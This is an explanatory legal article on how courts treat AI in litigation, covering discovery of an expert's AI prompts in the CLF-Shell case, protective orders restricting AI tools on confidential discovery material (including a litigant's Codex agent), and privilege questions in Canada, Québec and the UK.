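The leading case on experts' prompts involves a much less embarrassing use of AI. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group in New England, sued Shell companies in 2021 over a fuel terminal on the waterfront in New Haven, Connecticut. CLF alleges that the companies failed to prepare the terminal for rising seas and stronger storms, which could wash oil and chemicals into nearby neighborhoods.

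CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to testify about what Shell knew of these risks and when. Shell had produced far more documents than she could read, so her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, loaded them onto a Microsoft cloud server and searched them with OpenAI's models. CLF says it rented the server only for this lawsuit.

According to Donovan (2026) in *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling*, which he drafted with ChatGPT's help, Oreskes and Kaurov discussed what to look for, such as documents about sea-level rise. Kaurov ran the searches, and Oreskes then read the results. She testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". CLF says AI did not write any of her report.

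Shell wanted the prompts and outputs, and in December 2025 it asked the court to order CLF to produce material on the use of AI or, failing that, to penalize CLF for not preserving it, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*. It had also objected to Kaurov putting Shell's confidential files into an AI service, but the two sides settled that point in April 2026.

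### Farrish's order of May 18

Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell on May 18, 2026, in a short text entry on the docket. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first federal decision to require an expert to disclose AI prompts as part of her method.

CLF argued that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery. Farrish disagreed, reasoning that an opponent may examine an expert's methodology and that Oreskes's methodology included how she "culled down" Shell's documents. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable, Court Rules* (2026) quotes most of the order.

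CLF also argued that the prompts were notes, and so were covered by the two sides' agreement not to seek each other's "expert notes, drafts, or communications". Farrish replied that an agreement must be "quite clear" before it can block relevant discovery, and that this one was not. One reader of eDiscovery Today objected in a comment that the two sides had plainly meant to keep the whole drafting process private, and that prompts sound like communications. The first point is reasonable, although the agreement dates from August 2024 and does not mention AI. The second depends on whether a person can communicate with a chatbot. If ChatGPT is only a tool, as Patti held, then a prompt is like a search in a library catalog and is not a communication.

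Finally, CLF argued that it had nothing left to produce because Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts, and Shell already had those terms. Farrish did not accept this at face value, because Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in a sworn declaration.

Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) explains why the distinction fails. An ordinary search for "sea level" finds documents that contain those words. A language model needs an instruction, for example to read each document and list those that discuss sea-level rise. The model may pick out a memorandum about flooded docks that never uses the phrase, or miss one that does. Shell could not judge the search from the words "sea-level rise" without the rest of the instruction.

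Farrish ordered CLF to revise its formal answers by June 1 and either disclose any other prompts or state, after a diligent search, that it had no more. He did not find that more prompts existed, but Shell could ask for sanctions if CLF's statement later proved false.

### The stay and Oliver's decision

On June 1, CLF asked District Judge Vernon Oliver to overturn the order and suspend it in the meantime. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF said the order would force it to disclose material that did not exist. Oliver granted the stay on June 3. Shell opposed it, arguing that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026).

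Many observers thought CLF had a good chance on a technical point. Shell had requested the prompts by email rather than formally, as the rules require, and courts in Connecticut usually refuse to enforce informal requests. In June, Minerva26 considered this the argument most likely to decide the matter. But CLF had answered the emailed requests in September 2025 with signed objections, none of which mentioned the use of email as a problem.

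On November 20, 2026, Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections, affirmed Farrish's order, lifted the stay and gave CLF until December 18 to comply. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) covers this ruling. The case is now called *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises* because Shell Oil left the lawsuit in 2025 and Equilon, which trades as Shell Oil Products US, remains a defendant.

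Oliver affirmed Farrish's order and gave his own reason, holding that the prompts Oreskes's team had used to decide which documents she would read were part of "the basis" for her opinions under Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i). District judges review magistrate judges' discovery orders leniently, so simply affirming the order would not have shown that Oliver agreed with every step of Farrish's reasoning.

Oliver's reason goes further than Farrish's because the basis for an expert's opinion belongs in the report even if no one asks for it, while an opponent has to request material about methodology. On this view, an expert who searches documents with AI has to disclose the prompts in the report. Otherwise, the party that hired the expert may face a motion to exclude her.

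It is debatable whether "basis" extends that far. Historians have long sent assistants to archives, and nobody expects a report to list every instruction they gave or every box the assistants opened. Shell also wrote or received most of these documents, so if the model missed a memorandum that contradicts Oreskes, Shell can find it and ask her about it in front of the jury.

Shell could still learn from the prompts how the documents were selected, which it can't learn from its own files. An instruction to find documents about sea-level rise is neutral, but one to find documents in which Shell hid what it knew about sea-level rise would leave out much of what might help Shell, and Oreskes would never have seen that material. A human assistant can answer questions about such instructions years later, but a model can't, so the written prompt may be the only evidence. That is a good reason to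 let Shell have the prompts when it asks, but a weaker reason to require them in every report.

### The missing record of the prompts

CLF may have little to hand over. It told Shell in August 2025 that "no experimental prompts were stored". That December, Kaurov declared that he "did not export or preserve a complete native prompt/output log". By June 2026, CLF maintained that no log existed in any form.

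Kaurov's statement does not rule out an incomplete record. He accessed the models through code rather than the ChatGPT website, so some of his instructions may survive in the program he wrote. Minerva26 points out that CLF also has to ask Microsoft, which may keep prompts temporarily to monitor for abuse. The searches took place between March and July 2025, so any temporary copies are probably gone.

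Although the record is missing, the order requires CLF to search for the prompts, disclose what it finds and sign a statement about the rest. The court did not punish CLF for the missing record. A false statement could bring sanctions under Rule 37(b). If CLF honestly states that the prompts are gone, Shell could still argue that CLF should have kept them.

Rule 37(e) covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it. The judge can order measures to remedy the other side's harm, such as letting Shell tell the jury about the missing prompts. The most severe penalties, including dismissal, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. Nothing made public so far suggests that Kaurov meant to do that, and few researchers in early 2025 would have thought of their prompts as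 evidence.

CLF's greater risk is losing Oreskes as a witness. Shell had already asked Oliver to exclude her testimony, and it can now add that nobody can check how she chose her documents. Shell can also use Oliver's reading of "basis" to argue that Oreskes's report was incomplete, as the Ford expert's was. CLF can answer that the Ford expert got facts from his interviews, while Oreskes used the prompts only to find documents that Shell already had.

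### If CLF's lawyers had chosen the documents

Lawyers have long argued that their selection of documents from a large collection is protected work product, and the Third Circuit agreed in *Sporck*. *Tremblay* supports the same argument for prompts. A lawyer who tells a model to find every document on storm damage, and then every document on insurance, reveals much about how she plans to argue the case.

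This did not help CLF, because Oreskes and Kaurov had made the selection. They discussed the searches with each other, but only communications between an expert and the party's lawyers are protected.

If CLF's lawyers had run the searches and sent Oreskes 400 documents, Shell could have learned which documents she considered but probably not the prompts that produced them. The rules therefore seem to favor a party that lets its lawyers choose what the expert reads. However, Shell's lawyer could then ask Oreskes at trial who picked her documents, and she would have to say that CLF's lawyers did, which most experts would like less than having to explain a prompt.

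Parties have more freedom when they use AI to find documents that an opponent has requested. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, a federal court in California treated such a search much like older computer-assisted review. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) concludes that courts still resist "discovery on discovery" (demands to know how the other side searched) unless there is evidence that the search missed something. Farrish did not require such evidence from Shell, because CLF planned to present Oreskes's conclusions to a jury.

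The type of AI service made no difference here. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) suggests that the treatment of prompts depends on who wrote them, for what purpose and under what terms of service. Kaurov used an enterprise service on a server reserved for the case, which is about as careful as a researcher can be with confidential files. This precaution helped settle the complaint about Shell's confidential documents, but the other side can examine a testifying expert's methods however securely she works.

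## Morgan, Jeffries and Airbnb: putting an opponent's confidential files into AI tools

Work product protection covers what a litigant writes while preparing a case. It gives her no rights over the documents her opponent hands over in discovery, and a protective order often limits who may see them and how she may use them. If she pastes a company's confidential sales report into ChatGPT and asks what it means, her question may be protected, but she may still have broken a court order. Patti applied both rules in *Warner*. He first barred both sides from uploading confidential documents to AI platforms, and later protected the plaintiff's ChatGPT materials.

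Warner avoided waiver because OpenAI was unlikely to pass her drafts to Gilbarco, but that argument does not help someone who uploads the other side's files. A company that produces documents under a protective order knows its opponent will see them, but wants to keep them from everyone else, including AI providers.

A protective order that does not mention AI may still forbid uploading confidential files to an AI tool. The original order in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* prohibited disclosure of confidential information "in any fashion", with listed exceptions, and Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell thought that sending such information to an AI provider that stores it might already violate the order. *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) reports that most protective orders from before mid-2025 do not mention AI, and that few courts have tested whether their general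 wording covers it.

### The terms a provider must accept under Morgan

Morgan and V2X agreed that their order should address AI but proposed different clauses. V2X wanted to ban software that passed confidential information on to another provider, unless the user had checked that provider's security and contracts and could delete the material. It also wanted to ban training on the material. Morgan would have allowed any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms did not let the provider train on the data or have its staff review it.

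Dominguez Braswell rejected both versions. She thought Morgan's dealt mostly with unauthorized access and was too vague about the other risks of popular AI tools. V2X's version seemed to her to be written to fit V2X's own contracts with AI companies.

Her clause bars both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract prohibits the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. The contract must also prohibit disclosure to third parties unless the service cannot work without it, and any third party that receives the information must accept equally strict duties. The contract must let the user delete the information on request, and the user must keep written proof of all these terms.

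A consumer account with training switched off might meet the first condition but fail the second. Anthropic's February 2025 policy, for instance, allowed disclosure to regulators. Even enterprise tools may fail the second condition if it is read literally, because no provider can promise to ignore a court order. A judge would probably not reject a tool for that reason alone, but the clause has no exception for court orders.

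Bush considers this the best starting point for ordinary civil cases, because enterprise contracts usually contain similar terms. He contrasts it with orders in two criminal cases in Washington state, which require a provider that keeps rights to the data to agree to be covered by the protective order. Few providers will do that for a single case. JetStream Security's *Nevada Federal Court Bars Uploading Discovery Into Public AI Tools* describes a more lenient order in *Stansfield v. IBM*, which permits public tools if the user can configure them not to train on the other side's data.

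### Jeffries and documents nobody marked confidential

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, people living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City say its emissions injured them. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell had already restricted the use of AI with confidential documents. A party had to tell the others which tool it planned to use and let them object. It had to use the tool in a secure environment, delete the confidential information when the case ended, and make sure the information wasn't used to train any tool except one used only for this lawsuit.

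On March 25, 2026, five days before the *Morgan* order, Mitchell extended these restrictions to everything the parties produced in discovery, so in practice neither side can put even an unmarked document into a public AI tool. Law360's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026) notes that a party must give written notice before using any AI tool on discovery materials.

The extension is harder to justify than the original restriction, because the residents may still post unmarked documents on a website or give them to reporters. They argued that uploading a document to a chatbot could do no more harm than either of these. Mitchell replied that public AI tools could become a central repository that makes information available on a new scale, and that nobody could effectively get it back. This reply is not very convincing, because anyone can copy a document from a public website,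 and AI companies collect training data from websites, so the document could end up in the same model. Chatbots also don't normally let strangers browse what other users have uploaded.

Mitchell had a better argument about volume. Companies in large cases hand over masses of material, much of it irrelevant, and usually may not redact parts of a document just because they are irrelevant. The residents would probably post only a few revealing documents online, but they might upload the whole collection to a chatbot for analysis. Mitchell worried that companies expecting this would produce less or redact more. She also accepted that if a company produced a privileged letter by mistake, it could not retrieve the letter once a model had trained on it.

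There was little evidence for the restriction. The defendants offered no statement from a cybersecurity expert and no example of a document that would cause trouble. Mitchell counted it against the residents that they never directly answered the claim that deleting material from an open tool is practically impossible. That claim assumes the tool trains on whatever users enter, which depends on the provider's terms and the user's settings.

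The residents also invoked the First Amendment. Mitchell answered that the order did not stop them from publishing unmarked documents, and that the Supreme Court allows limits on material obtained through discovery if there is good cause. She found good cause in the facts of this case, where the defendants belong to an industry the government treats as critical infrastructure and two of them are subject to European privacy law. Bush warns that a lawyer who asks for the same terms in a routine contract dispute may look obstructive.

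### A duty to certify first

Neither Dominguez Braswell nor Mitchell had to penalize anyone for breaking an AI clause. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* called the consequences of a breach an open question. On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland gave one answer in *Airbnb, Inc. v. Tillman*, a trademark case in the same Kansas district as *Jeffries*. Airbnb's opponent, Alan Tillman, is representing himself.

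The clause he broke came from a court form. The Kansas court announced changes to its standard protective order in its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to Local Rules* (2026). The order now tells parties to discuss whether they intend to use AI on confidential information. An optional paragraph in the court's *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* applies to a party that "submits" such information to an AI tool. That party must use the tool in a secure environment, ensure that it can delete the information at the end of the case, and ensure that nobody unauthorized can see the information or the results.

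Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that Airbnb and Tillman adopted the paragraph with two changes. Their version, which the court entered on March 6, applied to a party that "intends to submit" confidential information and required that party to "first certify in writing" each safeguard to the other side. Someone who chose a safe tool could comply with the form without telling anyone, but Tillman would violate the revised clause if he started without a certificate, however safe his tool was.

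### The Codex workspace and the local folder

Airbnb gave Tillman confidential marketing data, campaign reports, settlement agreements, enforcement correspondence and an expert's report. In April it reminded him by email of the procedures he had to follow "before uploading" its documents to an AI tool, and he replied that he would make sure he complied.

At his deposition on July 29, Tillman testified that ChatGPT had helped him write almost all of his papers for the lawsuit. He insisted that he had not uploaded Airbnb's files, which were on his own hard drive, but acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report. Two weeks later, he explained in an email that he kept all the case materials in a folder on his D: drive and had allowed a Codex desktop project to access the folder when it performed litigation tasks. Codex is OpenAI's AI agent, a program that can open files and carry out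 a series of steps on a user's computer. Tillman ran it through his ChatGPT account.

His claim that he had uploaded nothing was true in a narrow sense, because he had not attached a file to a chat. But the language model behind an agent like Codex normally runs on the provider's servers. For the model to review a report on Tillman's drive, the agent has to send it text from the report, even though the original file stays on the drive.

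An agent also chooses some of the files it opens, so its user may not know what he has sent, whereas someone who attaches files to a chat one by one does. If Tillman had asked Codex to find every mention of a certain date in the case folder, it might have read one of Airbnb's settlement agreements, even though he had never mentioned settlements.

Tillman's best point was that Airbnb itself had written of "uploading". But the protective order used the word "submit", and at a conference on September 8 Wieland told him she could not believe "under any read of the English language" that giving Codex access to all the confidential documents was not submitting them. In October she temporarily barred both sides from giving AI platforms access to each other's confidential information.

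Tillman then asked her to rewrite the clause so that an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a confidential document would count as submission even if the file stayed on the user's computer. Wieland found the change unnecessary and pointed out that Tillman would have violated his version too, because his program had intentionally reviewed Airbnb's documents.

That leaves some doubt about whether a person submits files by giving an agent access to a folder it never opens. Robinson reads the ruling as treating access itself as submission, and Wieland's remark in September supports him. But Tillman's program had read at least one confidential report, so the ruling could rest on that narrower ground. Robinson's broader reading fits this clause better, because the clause required a certificate from anyone who intended to submit documents, and Tillman showed that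 he intended Codex to use the documents when he gave it the folder for litigation tasks.

### Why Tillman could not promise deletion

The clause required Tillman to certify that he "can delete all Confidential Information from the AI tool." He told Airbnb that he could delete the case folder and the outputs saved on his computer, but could not "independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems."

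He was right, because a provider may keep copies of a deleted conversation for a time, or for longer under a court order like the one against OpenAI. The user cannot inspect the provider's servers to check whether the copies are gone.

Some customers can get zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store prompts and outputs. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the exceptions vary by provider, so a careful user would still have to read the contract. A company that chooses zero retention may also have to justify that choice later. On December 3, the day after Wieland's ruling, the Attorney General told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records can reliably show how it used AI.

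Airbnb's lawyers could not inspect OpenAI's backups either. If the clause required personal knowledge of those backups, hardly anyone could use a hosted AI tool on confidential documents. Accepting a certificate based on the provider's contractual promise to delete would be more sensible, and is all that Dominguez Braswell's clause requires. Tillman said he had used at least a Business-level account throughout the case, so he might have had such a promise to rely on. But he never offered a certificate before using the tool, so Airbnb had no chance to object.

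A model that runs entirely on the user's own computer would avoid the problem because no provider receives the documents. With such a model, Tillman could have certified deletion himself. It might not satisfy the *Morgan* clause, which requires a contract with a provider, but a judge would have little reason to forbid it.

### What Wieland granted and refused

Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using any AI-enabled program to access or review material that Airbnb has designated confidential. Tillman must also move those files to where his AI tools can't access them, on a schedule that runs from December 9 to December 31, and pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion.

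She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case and declined to strike the filings he had prepared with it. Striking them would have been a drastic penalty for mishandling documents. He said ChatGPT had helped with nearly everything he filed, so he could have lost most of his defense, and there is no public report that any of the documents reached an outsider other than the AI provider.

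The permanent bar is stricter than the clause Tillman violated, because it applies even to a tool that meets all three safeguards. It may also be hard to comply with, because many PDF readers and word processors now include AI features. On a literal reading, he may need to find an older program to read Airbnb's documents. Either side can still object to the district judge.

### The three orders compared

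| | *Morgan* | *Jeffries* | *Airbnb* (clause entered in March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Confidential information | Everything produced in discovery | Confidential information |
| Conditions for the tool | A contract that bars training and most disclosure and allows deletion | Secure environment, deletion, and no training unless the tool serves only this case | Secure environment, deletion, and no access by unauthorized people |
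| User's duty | Keep written proof of the contract terms | Notify the other parties and let them object | Certify the safeguards in writing before submission |
| Heaviest burden | People who cannot get an enterprise account | Parties with large productions to analyze and little money | People who cannot confirm what the provider deletes |

The *Airbnb* clause is the only one without an express rule on training. Its deletion requirement may have much the same effect, since a user can hardly promise to remove information from a model that has already been trained on it.

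### Litigants who cannot afford a compliant tool

These clauses apply equally to both sides, but a law firm can buy an enterprise tool more easily than a person suing a former employer without a lawyer. Such people are already benefiting from AI. Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York, said she had seen better pleadings from pro se litigants but had also received a plausible brief that cited nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

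The restrictions prevent the use of AI for reading the other side's documents, the task where a law firm's advantage in staff matters most. The other side also decides which documents to mark confidential. If an employer produces 6,000 pages and marks 5,000 of them confidential, a former employee can use a free chatbot on only the other 1,000.

Dominguez Braswell addressed this objection more openly than the other two judges. She wrote that her clause "disadvantages pro se litigants" and would, for now, exclude most if not all mainstream free and cheap tools. In a footnote she asked how people without money for better AI would keep up with large firms, but did not answer. She decided that the risk to confidential information mattered more. She noted that Morgan could still use AI for work that did not involve it, and strongly cautioned both sides against marking too much as confidential.

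A caution helps only if someone enforces it. The Kansas form lets a party challenge a confidentiality label and requires the side that applied the label to prove it is necessary. But the challenger must first try to settle the dispute with the other side and arrange a telephone conference with the judge, and must treat the document as confidential in the meantime. A person without a lawyer could spend weeks on this process before being allowed to ask ChatGPT about a few hundred pages.

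Mitchell was less sympathetic to complaints about cost, but the residents in *Jeffries* had lawyers. They had not estimated the extra expense, and she observed that people who bring class actions know they are expensive. She also accepted the defendants' argument that the restriction put the same financial burden on both sides. That reasoning would be a poor answer to someone like Morgan, because a closed tool takes a much larger share of a small budget even if the price is the same for everyone.

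Bush calls a complete ban "particularly burdensome" for Michael Fiorito, a pro se plaintiff in Minnesota whose protective order forbids putting confidential data into any generative AI platform. Yet Bush recommends the same kind of ban for cases with pro se litigants, because it is simple and almost impossible to violate by accident. Tillman's experience lends that argument some support, since he misunderstood a more flexible clause and now has to pay for the mistake. But a total ban would deny a pro se litigant a secure tool he could afford.

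Tillman's account suggests that some individuals can get business terms without a corporate purchasing department. If those terms forbid training and allow deletion, the gap may be smaller than Dominguez Braswell feared. A pro se litigant would still have to find the right contract, understand it and keep proof of it. Courts could make this easier by listing acceptable services in their form orders, or by having the wealthier side pay for a secure account when that side wants to mark thousands of pages confidential.

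## How the same questions look in Canada, Québec and the United Kingdom

Canadian lawyers have studied *Heppner* and *Warner* closely because they have no ruling of their own. Mondaq's *Privilege in the GenAI World* identified no reported Canadian decision on facts like Heppner's, and in mid-2026 Gilbertson Davis' *ChatGPT, do I have a case?* found no leading Canadian authority on AI and privilege. None appears to have followed by early December. The American rulings do not bind Canadian judges, and Canadian law differs on the point that defeated Heppner's work product claim. In Canada, a person preparing for litigation does not need a lawyer's involvement to be protected.

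### Two questions for Canadian lawyers

In *AI, privilege and litigation strategy* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), Sébastien Caron and Dany Guimond-Valcourt draw lessons from Heppner and Warner for lawyers in Canada and Québec. They think the two rulings only appear to reach opposite conclusions and together show how much depends on the facts. In their view, the main questions are now how someone used an AI tool in connection with a legal matter and whether they chose the right tool for the task.

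The first question explains the rulings well, since Heppner worked apart from his lawyers and Warner represented herself. The second explains less, because neither judge's work product ruling depended on the choice of tool. The tool did matter to Rakoff's finding on confidentiality, and it matters to any lawyer who handles clients' papers. Diab (2026), in *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, describes lawyers at small firms who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap but are not sure they can upload client documents without violating their duty of confidentiality.

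### A privilege that also limits searches

Canadians call attorney-client privilege "solicitor-client privilege". Under *Solosky v. The Queen*, a 1980 Supreme Court of Canada decision, it covers a communication between lawyer and client that involves seeking or giving legal advice and that they intend to be confidential. The Second Circuit's test is slightly stricter, because it also requires that they in fact kept the communication confidential.

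Caron and Guimond-Valcourt emphasize that the Supreme Court of Canada has turned this privilege from a rule of evidence, which only controls what a court may hear, into a substantive rule of law. The client therefore has a right that applies whenever someone tries to obtain the communication, including during a police search.

The Court took this step in *Descôteaux v. Mierzwinski* (1982). Police suspected a man of lying about his income to get legal aid, and they seized his application form from a legal aid office in Montréal. The Court held that the privilege can protect what an applicant tells such an office even before it accepts him as a client. The form lost its protection only because the alleged lies in it were the crime. In *R. v. McClure* (2001), the Court went further and called the privilege a principle of fundamental justice.

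This status would make a Canadian judge more reluctant to hold that a client gave up an existing privilege by accepting a website's terms, though it would not make Claude a lawyer.

### Professional secrecy in Québec

In Québec, the equivalent protection is professional secrecy, which section 9 of the Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms guarantees. People bound to professional secrecy by law may not disclose confidential information they received through their profession, even in court, unless the person who confided it agrees or a statute expressly allows it. Section 9 also requires judges to protect professional secrecy on their own initiative. A Québec judge would therefore have to consider whether secrecy protected the legal advice Heppner had typed into Claude, even if his lawyers barely mentioned it.

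Blakes' *Protecting Privilege in a Changing Legal Landscape* warns businesses that the rules differ in Québec. Accountants there, for example, owe their clients professional secrecy, although courts protect lawyers' secrecy more strictly. Claude is not a member of a regulated profession and no law binds it to secrecy, so section 9 would not directly cover what a user tells it. The section is more useful for a lawyer's advice that the client later shows to a chatbot.

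Québec law never presumes that a client has waived professional secrecy, but courts can infer a waiver from the client's conduct. In *Glegg v. Smith & Nephew* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a woman suing over a surgical implant had implicitly waived secrecy for medical information relevant to her claim. In the rest of Canada, courts usually start from a 1983 British Columbia decision, *S. & K. Processors*, which requires the holder to know of the privilege and voluntarily show an intention to waive it. Courts can sometimes find a waiver without that intention if fairness requires it, for instance when a party relies on part of a lawyer's advice in court.

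Caron and Guimond-Valcourt ask whether a client who reasonably believed an AI exchange was confidential could lose a fundamental protection simply because he or his lawyer used the tool. They expect the answer to depend on the facts. A client who pastes in his lawyer's email to ask what it means should usually keep the protection, because he is trying to understand the advice and nothing he does suggests that he wants to give the protection up. The case for waiver is even weaker if the lawyer uploaded the email without asking the client, because the right belongs to the client.

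### The email debates of the 1990s

In the 1990s, lawyers argued about whether email was too insecure for confidential advice. Caron and Guimond-Valcourt recall that courts eventually decided that using email is not enough to end professional secrecy. They think AI raises different issues because the technology itself processes and retains what a user enters and may use it for other purposes.

Only the last of these differs much from email, since email providers also store and scan messages but do not ordinarily train a language model on them. On this view, a court should ask what the provider could do with a particular conversation before deciding whether it was confidential.

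The two authors add that Québec lawyers "are not starting from a blank slate", because a provincial statute from 2001, the Act to establish a legal framework for information technology, already deals with confidential electronic documents. Section 34 requires anyone sending them to protect them by means appropriate to the mode of transmission. Under section 26, a person who entrusts a document to a service provider must first tell the provider how much protection it needs and who may see it. A law firm can do this in an enterprise contract. Someone with a free ChatGPT account can't, because OpenAI offers everyone the same terms and doesn't take instructions from individual users. That is a good reason for a lawyer to avoid consumer tools, but breaking the statute would not necessarily mean that the client had waived privilege.

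### Litigation privilege without a lawyer

The closest Canadian equivalent of work product protection is litigation privilege, which covers material prepared for the dominant purpose of current or expected litigation. The Supreme Court of Canada explained it in *Blank v. Canada* (2006). Sheldon Blank and his company had faced charges under pollution laws. After the prosecution ended, he sued the government and sought papers its lawyers had prepared for the criminal case. The Court held that litigation privilege had covered these papers but expired with the prosecution. His lawsuit did not revive it, because the suit concerned how the government had conducted that prosecution.

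Justice Morris Fish wrote that litigation privilege does not depend on a lawyer-client relationship. It gives parties a private zone in which to prepare, and people without lawyers need that zone as much as anyone. He also wrote that confidentiality is not essential to it. The privilege applies even to information that lawyers routinely collect from witnesses who have no wish to keep it secret.

The Court confirmed these points in *Lizotte v. Aviva* (2016). A regulator investigating an insurance adjuster in Québec had demanded an insurer's file on a fire claim. The insurer could withhold the documents it had prepared for litigation, because the regulator's statute did not clearly remove the privilege. The Court refused to weigh the privilege against the needs of each investigation. Law360 Canada's *U.S. decision suggests using generative AI may endanger privilege* takes the Canadian test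 from this case.

Canadian Lawyer's article correctly describes litigation privilege as a separate "zone of privacy", but its claim that all these protections ultimately rest on confidentiality is not quite right for litigation privilege after *Blank*. This matters for chatbots because Anthropic's privacy policy was a large part of the case against Heppner's privilege claim.

### Heppner's reports in a Canadian court

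If Heppner had lived in Toronto and police had found the same 31 documents in his house, he would still have difficulty claiming solicitor-client privilege. Ontario's Court of Appeal held in *General Accident v. Chrusz* (1999) that the privilege covers a client's dealings with an outsider only if the outsider's role is essential to the relationship between client and lawyer. Claude would probably fail that test, as it would under *Kovel*.

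Heppner could argue instead that the reports were his own notes for his lawyers and that Claude was only the software he used to write them. A judge would then have to decide whether Heppner meant the notes to be confidential, and would probably look at what he knew about Anthropic's terms.

Litigation privilege would give Heppner a much better chance, because his lawyers said the reports were about his defense to charges he expected. *Blank* shows that the privilege can apply to papers prepared for a criminal case. It would not matter that Rakoff found no request from counsel. Heppner would have to prove that the dominant purpose of each document was litigation, so a chat about how to reassure GWG's investors would not qualify, even if he also wondered what prosecutors would make of it.

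Prosecutors' one serious reply would be that Heppner had left the private zone or waived its protection. Fish was writing about information from witnesses, who are free to repeat it, whereas Heppner had given his own strategy to a company that reserved the right to share data with the authorities. The argument is reasonable, but to accept it the judge would have to treat a general term in a privacy policy as showing that Heppner intended to let prosecutors read the reports.

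Blakes' *AI and Legal Privilege* says that protection is broader in Canada than under New York law, although Rakoff was applying federal law, and leaves open how a Canadian court would decide a similar case. In Law Times' *Your client is using ChatGPT. Is that a privilege problem?*, the Toronto lawyer Robert Ben expects Canadian courts to be more flexible and to focus on the dominant purpose. He overstates *Heppner* when he describes it as effectively a rule that using consumer AI waives privilege, but his prediction is sound. In Canada, Heppner would probably have kept privilege over at least the reports about his defense.

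Warner would have had an easier case in Canada than in Michigan, because *Blank* expressly extends litigation privilege to people who represent themselves. But the Canadian privilege would not protect her for as long, because it ends with the lawsuit and any closely related ones. A person who keeps her old chats might have to produce them in an unrelated dispute years later. Blakes' *Prompts and Production* advises Canadians to assume that an opponent can obtain their prompts unless they have a valid claim of privilege.

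### What the Upper Tribunal decided

The United Kingdom does have a decision that mentions ChatGPT and privilege, although neither of the cases it covers was about privilege. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), three Upper Tribunal judges considered whether to report two sets of immigration lawyers to their regulators for citing nonexistent cases. ("UK" stands for an anonymous appellant.)

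Tahir Mohammed, the adviser in the first case, had relied on a fictitious decision called *Horleston*, whose citation belonged to an equal pay case. He thought he had probably clicked on Google's AI mode by accident. When the judges asked what else he used AI for, he said he had put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded decision letters from the Home Office, the government department responsible for immigration, for it to summarize. In the second case, brought by Fiza Munir, the solicitor Zubair Rasheed had filed arguments with several false citations. He said his brother had drafted the arguments.

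The tribunal referred Rasheed to the Solicitors Regulation Authority for the false citations and for failing to supervise his brother. Mohammed had already reported himself, so the tribunal did not refer him, but it said it would otherwise have done so because of the false citation. These were the only questions it had to decide.

The judges also said that putting client letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain", and that this breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. They advised lawyers who had done this to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. For summaries, they recommended "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

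Osborne Clarke points out that nobody had asked the tribunal to find that any particular document had lost its privilege. The remark was therefore made in passing, although the judges repeated it in their general conclusions and in the summary at the top of the decision, where it looks like a holding. DAC Beachcroft says this was the first time an English court or tribunal had addressed the issue directly, and that the remark may persuade the High Court but does not bind it.

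Commentary often gives the remark more weight than this. Hull & Hull's *Preserving Solicitor-Client Privilege in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) says that the tribunal reached a similar conclusion to Rakoff's. Jacklin-Levin's *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege* (2026) reports that the tribunal "held that a lawyer had waived privilege" and dates the ruling to April 2026. The judges in fact issued it on November 17, 2025, three months before *Heppner*, and Law Gazette gives its publication date as February 19, 2026. Many lawyers call the ruling *Munir*, which is confusing because the ChatGPT uploads had nothing to do with Munir's case.

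The reasoning is also weak. ChatGPT is not open-source software, because the public cannot inspect its code, and the judges seem to have meant that it is open to the public. More importantly, a conversation with ChatGPT does not normally appear on the internet. OpenAI stores it and may train on it, which can breach confidentiality without being publication. The decision letters were confidential but could hardly have been privileged against the Home Office, which wrote them. The emails to clients were probably privileged, but the clients had not agreed to the uploads, and the tribunal did not explain why they should lose their protection because of their lawyer's mistake.

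### Guidance for English judges and lawyers

The tribunal's language resembles official guidance issued shortly before its decision. Jacklin-Levin and Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away* both cite the October 2025 guidance for judges, under which they should treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". This is sensible advice for a judge with a confidential file, but it does not establish that the information has become public, or that a litigant who ignores the advice loses privilege.

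Hogan Lovells' *AI, privilege and the courts* describes the Bar Council's guidance for barristers as similarly careful. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued further guidance on AI on May 18, 2026, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*.

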